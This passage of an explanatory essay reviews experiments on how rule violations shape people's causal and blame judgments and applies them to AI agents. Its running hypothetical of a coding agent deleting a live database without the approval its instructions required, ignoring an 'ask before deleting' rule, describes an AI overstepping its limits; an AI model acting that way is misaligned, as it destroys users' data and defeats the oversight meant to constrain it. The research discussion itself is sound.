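The inputs are invented, so only the order of the scores is meaningful, and mainly the order within a row. The gap between the two scores in a row always equals the gap between the two normality values, so whoever acted less normally gets the higher causal score. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because they can change with the chosen inputs. Two rule-breakers score slightly higher here than two parties who behaved normally, but all four scores would be 0.84 if 0.2 were used in place of 0.1.

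The table also suggests that one side in a dispute gains less by pointing out the other's misconduct if it broke a rule too. Showing that the engineer broke a rule cuts the agent's score from 0.84 to 0.28 if the agent behaved normally, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 if the agent also broke a rule. This is because the normality of the engineer's behaviour affects only the check for sufficiency, which people make less often when the agent's behaviour was abnormal.

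### Tests with rules and with odds

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested for this difference with 1,000 people in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. They used five stories about two men, Sam and Brook. In one, a library has two copies of a new book. Each man either borrows a copy properly or, barred from borrowing by late fees, slips one into his bag. A third visitor then finds none left. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Sam caused the shortage. Across the five stories, Brook's wrongdoing lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points when Sam had behaved well and by 0.43 when he had not. In a second experiment, 3,000 people read about wires in a machine or organs in an alien, and the equivalent drops were 1.49 and 0.92.

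The formula implied this pattern before anyone looked for it, which counts in its favour. The invented values for P(C), 0.8 for a well-behaved agent and 0.1 for a rule-breaker, fit the sizes of the drops less well. The formula makes the drop proportional to P(C), so it should be eight times as large for the well-behaved agent, but the observed drops differed by a factor of about two or less. If ratings are proportional to the formula's output, people treated the forbidden acts as roughly half as normal as the permitted ones.

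Gill and colleagues' results also imply that Sam's rating was 1.87 points higher when both men did wrong than when neither did. For the wires and organs, the difference was only 0.06. If the two acts in each story are equally normal, the difference under the formula can be at most a quarter of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, 1.87 points is nearly a third. Ratings need not correspond exactly to the formula's units, but something else, perhaps a wish to blame, may have raised the ratings of the two wrongdoers.

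Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested odds instead of rules in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. In their casino game, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green one from the left and a blue one from the right. Pictures showed the share of winning balls in each box, which ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. 999 people rated how much drawing the green ball caused the win. Another 1,013 people rated a version in which either ball was enough to win. With the odds used as P, the formula's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 when both balls were needed and 0.64 when either was enough, where 1 would be a perfect match.

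The formula was least accurate when a draw was certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trend at lower odds suggested a rating of 0.41 to 0.44 for a certain green ball in the joint-cause game, but the actual average was 0.27. The odds of drawing blue also stopped affecting the green ball's rating when green was certain, although the formula predicts the largest effect there. If people regard a months-old permission as certain to be in place, they may overlook the engineer even more than the formula predicts.

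Gill and colleagues compare the formula with a measure that Quillien (2020) proposed. Someone imagines many versions of the day, with and without the deletion and with and without the permission. The deletion's causal strength is the correlation between deletion and loss across all of them, with no separate checks for necessity and sufficiency. A factor scores high if it makes a difference in a wide range of circumstances. In a joint cause structure, the score is the square root of P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(C)P(A)).

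Quillien's model fits the joint-cause casino ratings better, with a correlation of 0.87. In the either-cause game, its correlation is only 0.47. Adjusting each ball's score for the other's raises this to 0.64, the same as for Icard and colleagues' formula. Quillien's model also implies that the green ball should seem less causal in that game when the blue ball is more common, and Morris and colleagues found a small effect of this kind.

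With the same inputs for the database case, Quillien's model also scores the agent much higher than the engineer when only the deletion breaks a rule (0.88 against 0.15). But it gives each party 0.30 if both break rules and 0.67 if neither does. When both acts are abnormal, imagined versions of events that include one usually leave out the other, and neither act produces the outcome alone. The library thieves and their counterparts in the other stories instead received higher ratings when both did wrong. So the model is worse at predicting the effect of moral rules, although it is better at predicting the effect of odds in the joint-cause game.

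The models also give different results for an experiment that Woodward discusses. A player draws one ball from each of three urns, in which 1, 10 and 19 of the 20 balls are coloured, and wins with at least two coloured balls. When all three balls are coloured, people give the middle urn the highest causal rating. Quillien's correlation is also highest for that urn, at about 0.9 compared with 0.2 for each of the others. The formula of Icard and colleagues, applied directly, gives the urn with 19 coloured balls a slightly higher score, though Woodward gets the middle urn from their approach by choosing the most likely winning pair and then its rarer member. When the third ball is plain, so that the player needed both of the others, people give the rarest draw the highest rating. The formula gives the same result, but a correlation that doesn't take account of the actual draws is still highest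 for the middle urn.

Woodward also reports a result by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) that does not fit the formula. A ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both reach it, and barriers stop both of them. Either barrier is enough to keep the ball out, so the formula implies that people should pick the blocking that usually happens, but they split evenly. The formula may be a poor guide when the complaint is that something failed to happen, such as a missed backup that needed both an agent's command and an engineer's approval.

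### Putting custom and rule on one scale

The formula requires a single normality value for each act, however custom and rules combine to produce it. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) report four studies in which people's views of what is normal reflected both descriptive and prescriptive judgments. An earlier paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, similarly describes these views as a mixture of the average and the ideal. This does not establish how much weight each gets, and Icard and colleagues leave that open, assuming only that P rises with normality.

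The weights matter when custom and rule conflict, as at the company where staff and the agent routinely deleted live data without the required approval. The deletion might have a normality of 0.8 if custom dominates and 0.1 if the rule does. With a normal permission, moving from the first case to the second raises the agent's score only from 0.84 to 0.98, but lowers the engineer's from 0.84 to 0.28. Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story suggests that the rule would count for more, but people might give less weight to a trivial rule, or to one that the company had clearly stopped enforcing.

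Custom and rules may also not share a scale. Gill and colleagues reanalysed the casino ratings and found no sign of the pattern they had found with moral rules and malfunctions, although the formula implies that it should appear for every kind of norm. Frequency may affect causal judgments by a different route, or pictures of boxes with exact proportions may encourage people to treat the question as a mathematical puzzle. Repeating the test with stories about frequency would require a very large sample. Gill and colleagues estimate that detecting the pattern reliably takes about 1,500 participants even for moral rules, and frequency has smaller effects in stories.

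They also cite studies by Danks and colleagues (2014) and by Samland and Waldmann (2014) on a related task, in which people infer causes from information about what happened. Rules seemed to affect people's answers when the information came as a story but not when it came as numbers. If the same is true of AI incidents, an engineer studying a table of deletion rates may give the agent's breach of a rule less weight than a customer who reads about the incident in the news.

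## Whether the effect concerns causation or blame

According to the counterfactual account, the norm effect arises from how people think about causes, but other researchers think it arises from blame or responsibility. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, give an example that shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Mark is rollerblading along a footpath behind Lauren when a cat jumps out and startles her. She steps into his way and they collide. Most people say that the cat caused the accident, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the footpath, most say that Mark caused it. The rule may lead them to imagine Mark staying off the path, which would have prevented the collision. But it also gives them a reason to blame Mark, and that may be what changes their answer.

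### Three other explanations

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people exaggerate the causal role of anyone they want to blame. According to his culpable control model, the ordinary idea of a cause has nothing to do with right and wrong, and people ought to work out what someone did and intended before deciding whether to blame them. He considers the norm effect a mistake because people often disapprove of the person first and then look for facts that would justify blame, including a large part in causing the harm. Chislenko's *Causal Blame* likewise counts a tendency to exaggerate a person's causal role among the central characteristics of blaming people.

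Alicke's 1992 study described a speeding driver who hit another car. In one version he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants appeared to consider him more of a cause when he was hiding cocaine, although his reason for hurrying had no bearing on the collision. The philosopher Justin Sytsma later repeated the study and found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving. As Güver and Kneer explain, that would be a legitimate reason to hold him more responsible for a crash, so the original result may not show bias.

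Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think that people who show the norm effect are using the word "cause" correctly. In their view, "Mark caused the accident" means something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident", so if breaking a rule makes him more responsible, it also makes him more of a cause. Only facts that properly bear on responsibility should have this effect, such as what a person knew, wanted or was able to do, and not the person's race, gender or general character. In support of this view, Sytsma found that breaking a norm made only a marginal difference to causal ratings once he controlled for what the person knew and wanted.

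Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, suspect that the effect comes from an ambiguity in the question participants are asked. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can ask what his actions contributed or whether he is accountable for the result. Someone who reads it the second way is giving an opinion about accountability rather than causation. Samland and Waldmann report five experiments that favour this explanation over both Alicke's and the counterfactual account. They argue that people's answers follow their judgments of accountability, which depend on whether someone acted intentionally and knew the rule, as well as on whether the act was abnormal.

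Samland and Waldmann can also cite learning tasks in which rules did not affect people's answers, from their earlier *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations* and from the work of Danks and colleagues. These results are weaker evidence against the counterfactual account than they first seem. On that account, norms don't change people's understanding of what depends on what, and matter only later, when people choose among the factors behind a particular event. A task that measures only what people have learned about dependence should therefore show no norm effect.

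All three rival accounts link the norm effect to blame or responsibility, but they disagree about whether anyone has made an error. According to Alicke, people overestimate what the rule-breaker contributed. Sytsma and his colleagues argue that people judge correctly and philosophers have misunderstood the word "cause". On Samland and Waldmann's account, people may understand the causes accurately, but the experimenters failed to elicit that understanding. Sytsma (2021) adds in *The Responsibility Account* that the explanations also differ over how widely the effect should occur, including which norms should produce it. Researchers have therefore looked for norm violations for which nobody is to blame.

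### A good result and a faulty machine

Reuter and colleagues point out that Professor Smith was wrong to take the pen both because it broke a rule and because it had a bad effect. Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* argues that explanations based on blame depend on the bad effect, because they require people to judge that the professor is to blame for the receptionist's problem. The counterfactual account needs only the broken rule. To test between these explanations, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote two stories in which, they thought, something violated a norm but nobody would be to blame for the outcome. Their study had 3,422 participants, including 327 philosophy professors or people with doctorates in philosophy.

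In the drug case, a hospital intern wants to give a patient a new drug for kidney problems. He needs a pharmacist to confirm that there is enough in stock and a doctor to confirm that the drug is appropriate. The pharmacist signs off. The doctor knows that the drug can have very dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids its use for kidney problems, but signs off anyway. The patient recovers immediately and suffers no ill effects. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery averaged 3.9, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist's.

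Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, so Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that breaking a norm affects causal judgments even without blame. This result is hard to explain on Alicke's account, because people who disapproved of the doctor should, if anything, be reluctant to credit him with curing the patient. Sytsma's account can explain it more easily, since a doctor who overrides a policy could be responsible for a good result as well as a bad one. But the doctor's and pharmacist's decisions also differed in another way. The doctor had to judge whether the treatment was right for the patient, while the pharmacist only checked the stock, so people might have rated the doctor's decision higher even if he had broken no rule.

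The Machine Case involves no people. A machine short-circuits if its black wire and red wire touch the battery together. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both touch it and the machine short-circuits. Agreement that the red wire caused this averaged 4.9, and agreement that the black wire did averaged 2.7. The philosophers showed the same preference, averaging 5.3 for the violator and 3.5 for the other factor in both stories. Hitchcock and Knobe think this makes it much less likely that participants were simply confusing causation with something else.

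Hitchcock and Knobe had assumed that no one could literally blame a wire. *Crossed Wires* (Sytsma, 2021) tested this assumption in six studies of the Machine Case with 1,492 participants. Participants tended to say that the red wire was responsible and to blame, and these judgments showed the same norm effect as causal judgments. Sytsma concludes that participants were using the words in a broadly normative sense that was not distinctively moral. In this sense, a part can be at fault because it isn't where it should be.

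The Machine Case therefore no longer shows that people separate causes from responsibility. But Sytsma's result does not settle which judgment comes first. People might blame the red wire only because they already think it caused the short circuit. Chislenko notes that we blame faulty brakes for a car crash and rain for a bad mood, and calls this "merely causal" blame. Rain violates no norm when it spoils someone's mood, so "blame" sometimes means little more than "cause". If participants used the word that way, their blame of the wire would result from the norm effect and could not explain it.

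The same ambiguity could affect studies of AI agents. Malle and colleagues hold that only someone able to understand norms can be a proper target of blame, which rules out a wire. Someone who says that a coding agent is "to blame" for deleting a database may be judging it as they would a careless employee, or may mean only that it caused the deletion, as they might say of a misplaced wire. A survey that asks only how much blame the agent deserves would not distinguish between these two meanings.

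### Gardeners, fertilisers and a vending machine

Samland and Waldmann found that a moral violation affected causal judgments about the person who committed it but not about the tool that person used. Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, repeated one of Samland and Waldmann's experiments. In the scenario, Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who each look after a third of his plants alone and share the remaining third. Tom reads that using more than one kind of fertiliser could damage the plants, and decides that both men should use only A-X200. Alex uses it, but Benni uses B-Y33. The plants they share dry up.

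People tended to prefer Benni over Alex as the cause, but this preference didn't carry over to the chemicals. Samland and Waldmann argue that people take a question about a gardener to be about responsibility and a question about a chemical to be about causation. They also see the result as evidence against the counterfactual account. On that account, if Benni's disobedience makes people imagine that he followed instructions, they should also imagine that he didn't use his fertiliser, B-Y33, and so judge both to be causes.

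Phillips and Kominsky reply that people may imagine changes more selectively than this. They might think about what Benni could have done differently without considering that the chemical could have been different. To test this, Phillips and Kominsky first asked participants whether it was relevant to consider alternatives to what each gardener did, to each application of fertiliser, or to each chemical. They then asked about causes, and analysed answers from the 439 people who had understood the story.

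The answers about alternatives followed a similar pattern to the answers about causes. People who thought it relevant to consider what a gardener could have done differently also tended to call him a cause, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with only 0.28 for the chemicals. Participants answered the question about alternatives first, so their answers about causes couldn't have influenced those answers. But they may already have settled on a cause while reading, so this experiment can't show that the alternatives came to mind first.

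A second experiment concerned a vending machine in an academic department. Two of its levers produce pencils, and another produces an eraser but often malfunctions and drops a broken pencil as well. Professor Smith pulls the red lever and an assistant pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, professors are not allowed to take pencils from the machine, and Smith knows this. In another, there is no such rule, but the red lever is the faulty one. Smith, who is new to the department, just wants an eraser and doesn't know about the fault.

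When Smith broke the rule, people tended to favour Smith over the assistant as the cause, but didn't favour the red lever over the black one. When the red lever malfunctioned, they favoured it over the black lever, but didn't favour Smith over the assistant. In the story, the fault happened regularly, and participants rated it as likely, so rarity can't explain the result. Phillips and Kominsky analysed responses from 258 of the 403 people they recruited, because the others failed at least one question about the story.

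A question about a lever seems unlikely to be about moral accountability. Samland and Waldmann's explanation could still be right about professors and gardeners, but the lever would need a different explanation. The lever is less of a problem for Sytsma, because people may hold a faulty lever responsible, as they did the red wire. The vending machine case therefore supports the counterfactual account more strongly against Samland and Waldmann's explanation than against Sytsma's.

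In another experiment, Phillips and Kominsky gave 601 people the version of the story in which nobody breaks a rule and both levers work. Before participants judged the causes, the researchers asked some of them to think of alternatives either to a person's action or to what an object did. They report that this affected causal judgments in the same way as moral violations and malfunctions had. This is better evidence for the counterfactual account than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed which alternatives people considered without giving them anyone to blame. Kominsky and Phillips defended the account again in a 2019 journal article, *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*.

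An AI agent can act, as Benni did, or be used by someone else, as his fertiliser was. If an engineer breaks company policy by running a coding agent on live servers, and the agent deletes data while working as its developer designed it to, the gardening study suggests that people would single out the engineer and not the agent. If the policy allowed the engineer to run the agent but the agent malfunctioned, the vending machine study suggests that they would single out the agent. Both predictions are extrapolations, because an AI agent might be able both to disobey an instruction, which a chemical can't do, and to malfunction the way a lever does, which a gardener can't do.

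### Breaking a rule without knowing it

In different versions of the story, Benni used the wrong fertiliser because he simply decided to, mistook it for the right one, had never heard about Tom's decision, or believed a lie that Alex told to get him into trouble. His reason affected which causes people named, as Samland and Waldmann would expect if the answers were about accountability. But it also affected which alternatives people thought relevant, as the counterfactual account requires.

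Kirfel and Phillips's finding that ignorance of a norm reduces the norm effect is ambiguous for the same reason. They favour a counterfactual explanation, but Güver and Kneer point out that explanations based on blame or responsibility can also accommodate it. Someone who breaks a norm unknowingly is usually not to blame unless they should have known better. Kirfel and Lagnado argued in a separate 2021 paper that what people know also affects causal judgments about their atypical actions. That fits their earlier suggestion that foresight might explain the ratings in the parking story.

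The explanations' predictions might differ more for an AI agent that was never given a company's rule. If people think software can't be blamed, its ignorance can't reduce their blame, so a blame-based explanation would predict little change in its causal rating. The counterfactual account would predict a lower rating if ignorance made the agent's behaviour seem more normal. None of these experiments used an AI agent, so they don't show which prediction is right.

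### Silly and irrelevant rules

In many of the earlier stories, obeying the rule would have prevented the outcome, even if the rule had another purpose. If Zoe had obeyed her company's login policy, for example, there would have been no email. Güver and Kneer wrote stories in which the outcome would have been the same if the rule had been obeyed. *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms* (2023) reported experiments with 1,162 participants. Their 2025 paper includes those experiments and reports five in total, with 2,688 participants, all in the United States.

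In one story, based on a real criminal case, Mark is smoking at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd, and neither she nor the crowd knows that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites the powder, injuring several people. Some participants read a version with no rule, and others read that the festival had banned smoking. In another version, the organisers forbid people to go topless, but Mark attends in his underwear. In a third, they ask everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record. Mark agrees but then changes his mind, and the record attempt fails.

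In a second story, Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his block of flats. Sparks from a saw used by construction workers set them alight, and the fire spreads to the building and injures several tenants. The relevant rule bans storing objects near entrances. An irrelevant rule requires blue bags, while Mark's are grey but otherwise identical. A silly rule requires tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot, because many sailors live in the building.

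The table shows how much each violation raised Mark's causal rating compared with the version that had no rule. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Güver and Kneer had some participants rate a single version and others rate two versions side by side. The spread of ratings is measured differently in these two designs, so comparisons between them are approximate.

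| Rule that Mark broke | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version | Rubbish bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Participants who read a single version considered Mark more of a cause, more blameworthy and deserving of more punishment, even when his offence was failing to wear a green cap. When participants could compare the versions, more than 70 per cent gave Mark the same causal rating whether or not he broke the festival's dress rule, and more than 80 per cent did so for the cap. Güver and Kneer conclude that people themselves regard these rules as irrelevant once they notice that nothing else has changed, so the effect is a bias by the participants' own standards.

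Only about a third of participants gave Mark the same rating with and without the ban on smoking, so they seem to have distinguished a rule that mattered from one that didn't. Seeing two nearly identical stories might also have led some to guess that the researchers were testing for consistency and adjust their answers, but that should have affected their answers about every rule.

These findings are a serious problem for the responsibility view. Sytsma had written that it "is imperative" for the view that the violation be connected to the outcome, and an undone sailor's knot has no connection to a fire. The view could be defended if people see a man who ignores minor rules as careless, and so think he should have foreseen the accident. Güver and Kneer tested this with 960 people who read about the rubbish bags and 680 who read about a shooting range. In the second story, a wild boar frightens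 a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of a bullet that Mark has just fired. The silly rule bans food and drink, but Mark has sneaked in crisps and a soft drink.

Half of the versions asked about foreseeability before participants learned of the accident. In those versions, breaking an irrelevant or silly rule had no significant effect on whether participants thought Mark could have foreseen injuries, but it still raised his causal rating. When participants already knew about the accident, they thought it more foreseeable if he had broken one of these rules. Güver and Kneer attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. What Mark knew or wanted did not explain the festival and rubbish-bag results either. Participants may have made some other relevant inference that the researchers did not ask about, but defenders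 of the responsibility view would need to identify it.

The silly rules also challenge the counterfactual account. If people imagine Mark wearing the cap, the powder still catches fire, so the missing cap should not make him a cause. Güver and Kneer call this evidence preliminary because they did not ask whether participants thought obeying the rule would have made the injuries less likely. People may also have imagined a different alternative, such as the organisers turning Mark away for wearing only underwear, which would have kept his cigarette out of the crowd.

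Another possibility is that breaking any rule makes people see everything Mark did as abnormal, so they imagine that he wasn't there at all. This would let the counterfactual account explain the results for silly rules, but it is hard to reconcile with Phillips and Kominsky's defence of that account, which explains the gardening and vending machine results by supposing that people change one detail and leave the rest alone. A defender would have to explain why people imagining an alternative separate a professor from a lever but not a cigarette from a cap.

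Alicke's view explains the effect of the silly rules most easily, since people could disapprove of Mark for ignoring any rule and then exaggerate his part in the accident. The festival and rubbish-bag results are consistent with this view, because the effect of every kind of rule on causal ratings was no longer statistically significant once Güver and Kneer controlled for blame ratings. But the same people gave both ratings after learning the outcome, so this result alone can't rule out that they blamed Mark because they thought he had caused the injuries.

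Alicke's view has more trouble explaining the results for relevant rules. It implies that rules have nothing to do with causation, yet most participants who could directly compare a man who had broken a relevant rule with a man who had broken no rule still gave the rule-breaker a higher causal rating. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist after people have had a chance to notice them. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that describing a choice in terms of lives lost or lives saved continues to affect people who have seen that the options are the same. The difference in ratings is also a problem for Samland and Waldmann, who would have to explain why people read one question in two different ways on the same page.

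Blame best explains the effect of silly rules, but it doesn't easily explain why the odds of a dice roll affect the causal rating of a coin flip, or why the norm effect reverses when one person's action was enough to cause the outcome. The idea that people consider alternatives to what happened explains those results better. Both processes could affect judgments when an AI agent breaks an important rule, and it would rarely be possible to tell from an incident how much each had contributed.

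### What depends on the explanation

If the norm effect is sound reasoning, the factor people name as the cause is a good place to start looking for a remedy, as Hitchcock and Knobe argue. In the drug case, a hospital that wanted more patients to receive the drug would need to encourage doctors to sign, since pharmacists already do. In the Machine Case, an electrician should move the red wire back to its proper place, since the black wire is already where it belongs.

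Hitchcock and Knobe regard blame as only one way of correcting what went wrong, since it works by trying to change a person's behaviour. Criticising a wire won't fix it, but naming it as the cause still helps an electrician know where to look. Naming an AI agent as the cause could be useful in the same way, whether or not people think it deserves blame.

This defence fails for the silly rules, because enforcing them would not have prevented the harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a live database, and an investigator finds that it also ignored a company rule about formatting log entries. Breaking that rule might make the agent seem more of a cause of the loss, but enforcing it would not prevent another deletion. An investigator can guard against this mistake by asking whether the loss would still have occurred if the agent had followed the rule.

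If blame distorts causal judgments, people who assign responsibility have a reason to correct for it. The distortion matters in court because judges often tell people to rely on the ordinary idea of a cause. In an English case from 1942, Lord Wright said causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it, and the US Supreme Court appealed to "the common understanding of causation" in 2014. Güver and Kneer worry that juries could exaggerate the causal role of defendants who broke an irrelevant rule. They suspect professional judges may do the same, since studies have found that legal experts share other biases with lay people, including hindsight bias.

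Güver and Kneer's experiments suggest that people might correct for the norm effect by comparing the case with an otherwise identical one in which nobody broke the rule. They have not tested this on jurors or investigators, and it would help most when the rule had no bearing on the harm. When an AI agent deletes data without the approval its instructions required, the violation is clearly relevant, so the comparison would probably leave much of the effect in place. Alicke would regard the remaining effect as a stubborn bias, while Sytsma would regard it as a correct judgment of responsibility.

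If Samland and Waldmann's explanation is right, an investigator who asks what caused a loss may get an answer about who should be accountable for it. Asking separately what each party's action contributed to the loss and who had a duty to prevent it would make this misunderstanding less likely.

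## Which norms people hold AI agents to

People can see an AI agent's behaviour as abnormal only if they have some idea of how it should behave. Readers of the pen story already know what to expect of professors, but for an AI agent they might apply the norms for employees, those for machines or a mixture of the two.

It may be hard to tell which kind of norm an agent has broken. If a hospital's AI agent sets a patient's drug dose at five times the standard, the family would see the same harm whether the agent had misread a damaged file, made an unusual choice that nobody had forbidden, or ignored a rule to ask a doctor first.

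### Whether people think a machine can do wrong

People in Sytsma's studies blamed a misplaced wire, so blaming a machine doesn't by itself show that people think it can break a rule. A better test is whether their blame depends on what the machine knew, because knowledge matters when someone does wrong but not when a part fails.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this with 513 people in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a dry season many people fall seriously ill, while in a rainy one nobody does.

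Participants considered the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, a human employee or a firm. They judged Jarvis more harshly for knowing about the pollution, and this held equally for all three. They were no more inclined to prefer the weaker phrase "had information" for the robot than for the human, which suggests that they meant "knew" literally. However, people who rate four similar phrases on one screen may just give them all the same number.

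When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the employee or the firm. It even received less than a robot whose pollution harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real damage, people want a human to answer for it. However, the difference between the two robots was barely significant when the robot knew of the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

The difference also did not reappear in a companion experiment with 347 people, reported in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. The robot always knew of a 20 per cent risk of pollution, but its abilities varied. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. The more advanced versions had those concepts and could work out what people were thinking. Participants considered the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it, but blamed the simplest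 one much less.

People may think that a machine has done something wrong without thinking it can fittingly be blamed. Studying judgments of such a robot could help settle the dispute over the norm effect. If its wrongful act raised its causal rating as much as a sophisticated robot's did, blame would be a poor explanation for the effect. Kneer and Stuart did not ask about causes, so their experiment does not test this.

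Stuart and Kneer also describe a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager that comes close to comparing a bad choice with a malfunction. People blamed robots more when a failure seemed to come from a lack of effort than when it seemed to come from a lack of ability.

What a machine is called also affects how much people blame it. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave people short accounts of accidents that differed only in whether they involved an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, the robot or machine is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impales a worker's shoulder. People blamed the robot more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in a study of 145 people and by 0.35 in another of 143. They also thought the robot had more self-control and more influence over events, which seems to explain much of the extra blame.

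In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot involved in a girl's death. Blame averaged 3.53 for a more sophisticated robot and 2.95 for a less sophisticated one. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint, so people were generally reluctant to blame either robot.

These studies are weak evidence about broken rules, because the accident accounts did not describe the robots as breaking any. They also can't separate blame from causation, since the blame score in the first two studies included agreement that the robot "caused this accident to happen". They suggest, however, that calling a product an "autonomous agent" could make people more willing to judge it as they would a person.

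Some norm violations seem to make a robot look more like an agent than others do. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, by Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or just stretched its hand. People reacted strongly to the cheating, cursing and insults, but only those whose robot had cheated were more likely to describe it as an agent afterwards. This may be because cheating looks like an attempt to win, whereas a curse could be a recording.

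### Disobedience and loyalty

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compared six kinds of wrongdoing: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In the second of two studies, 281 people read stories in which the culprit was either a human or an artificial agent, such as a robot, a website or a decision-making program. On a five-point scale, the average wrongness rating was 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for artificial agents. Blame ratings differed much more, averaging 3.88 for humans and 2.34 for artificial agents.

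The stories about subversion are the most relevant to an AI agent that ignores instructions. In one, a person turns up the television while their boss talks about his military service. In the other version, a smart home system does this while its user talks about his military service. When the culprit in these stories was human, 56.4 per cent of answers were that the behaviour was subversive and 18.1 per cent were that it wasn't wrong. For artificial agents, the figures were 20.7 and 39.1 per cent.

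If people judge AI agents in the same way, many won't see an ignored instruction as disobedience. But the smart home system broke no explicit instruction, and readers could easily have assumed that it didn't understand the situation. People would have less reason to assume this about a coding agent that has read "ask before deleting" and deletes anyway.

Maninger and Shank conclude that people blame artificial agents as much as humans for direct harm, but this holds only after a statistical adjustment for other judgments, including how wrong the act was, whether it was intentional and whether the culprit could have changed the outcome. Without the adjustment, artificial agents received less blame for harm too. The adjustment removes some of people's reasons for blaming machines less, since they thought humans had acted intentionally in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 44.2 per cent for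 artificial agents.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they describe robots, kiosks and simple programs, and most of the participants answered before they could have given a language model a task. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) updates this work with two experiments, involving 2,658 people in total, on language models that act on someone's behalf. Participants judged how appropriate various moves were in two economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything.

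People applied different norms to humans and language models. They disliked it when a model made an offer that was unfair to the person it was acting for. They also found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a model had made it, even though rejecting it was costly. But they thought rejecting other people's offers was equally appropriate for models and humans.

Generosity that people would admire in a human may therefore seem out of place in an AI agent, possibly because the agent is giving away its user's money. If so, people might object in the same way to a human representative, and the norm would be about loyalty to a client rather than about machines. An agent that offers a supplier unusually good terms could then break a norm that its user never thought to write down. The study concerns what people find appropriate, so it does not show whether breaking this norm would make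 the agent seem more of a cause of its user's losses.

### Whether people expect machines not to make mistakes

People might also hold machines to a stricter standard of accuracy, so that an error they would forgive in a colleague looks abnormal in an AI agent. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, review research that is consistent with this. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people tend to distrust algorithms after seeing them err. Later studies found that people penalise an algorithm's errors more harshly than comparable human errors, especially when the errors come early. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that these reactions may be partly due to unrealistic expectations of perfection.

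The formula of Icard and colleagues shows what an expectation of perfection could do in the database case. Suppose that the engineer's permission has a normality of 0.8, and that people give a mistaken deletion a normality of 0.5 if a human colleague makes it but 0.1 if an AI agent does. The causal score of whoever deleted the data is 0.90 for the colleague and 0.98 for the agent. The engineer's score is 0.60 when the colleague deletes the data and 0.28 when the agent does. The inputs are invented, but the result suggests that expecting perfection from the agent might reduce the apparent role of the engineer who left the permission in place more than it increases the agent's.

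However, distrust after an error is only indirect evidence of such an expectation. Someone who stops using a program after one mistake may think that the program will repeat it, whereas a person might learn from it. That prediction would be sensible even if the mistake seemed ordinary.

Studies of blame give mixed results. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Hong (2020) and by Liu and Du (2021) in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same accident. Hong attributed this to sympathy for the human driver, while Liu and Du attributed it to stronger negative feelings about harm caused by a machine. Neither explanation depends on people expecting automated drivers to be perfect. Dawtry and Callan, however, cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which people blamed a self-driving car less than they blamed the driver of an ordinary car.

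In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found little sign that people are averse to fallible machines in medicine. People rated doctors who followed an AI system's harmful advice as more reasonable than doctors who rejected its good advice. However, they were rating the doctors, and might have judged the system itself much more harshly.

The idea that machines should be error-free also combines two norms. People may believe that machines rarely make mistakes, which is a statistical norm, or that machines ought not to make them, which is a norm of proper functioning. Someone who has watched a coding agent break things every week will stop believing that its mistakes are rare, but may well still believe that it ought not to make them. In Phillips and Kominsky's vending machine story, the lever malfunctioned regularly and people still singled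 it out as the cause. Frequent failures might therefore do little to stop people from seeing an AI agent as the cause when it fails again.

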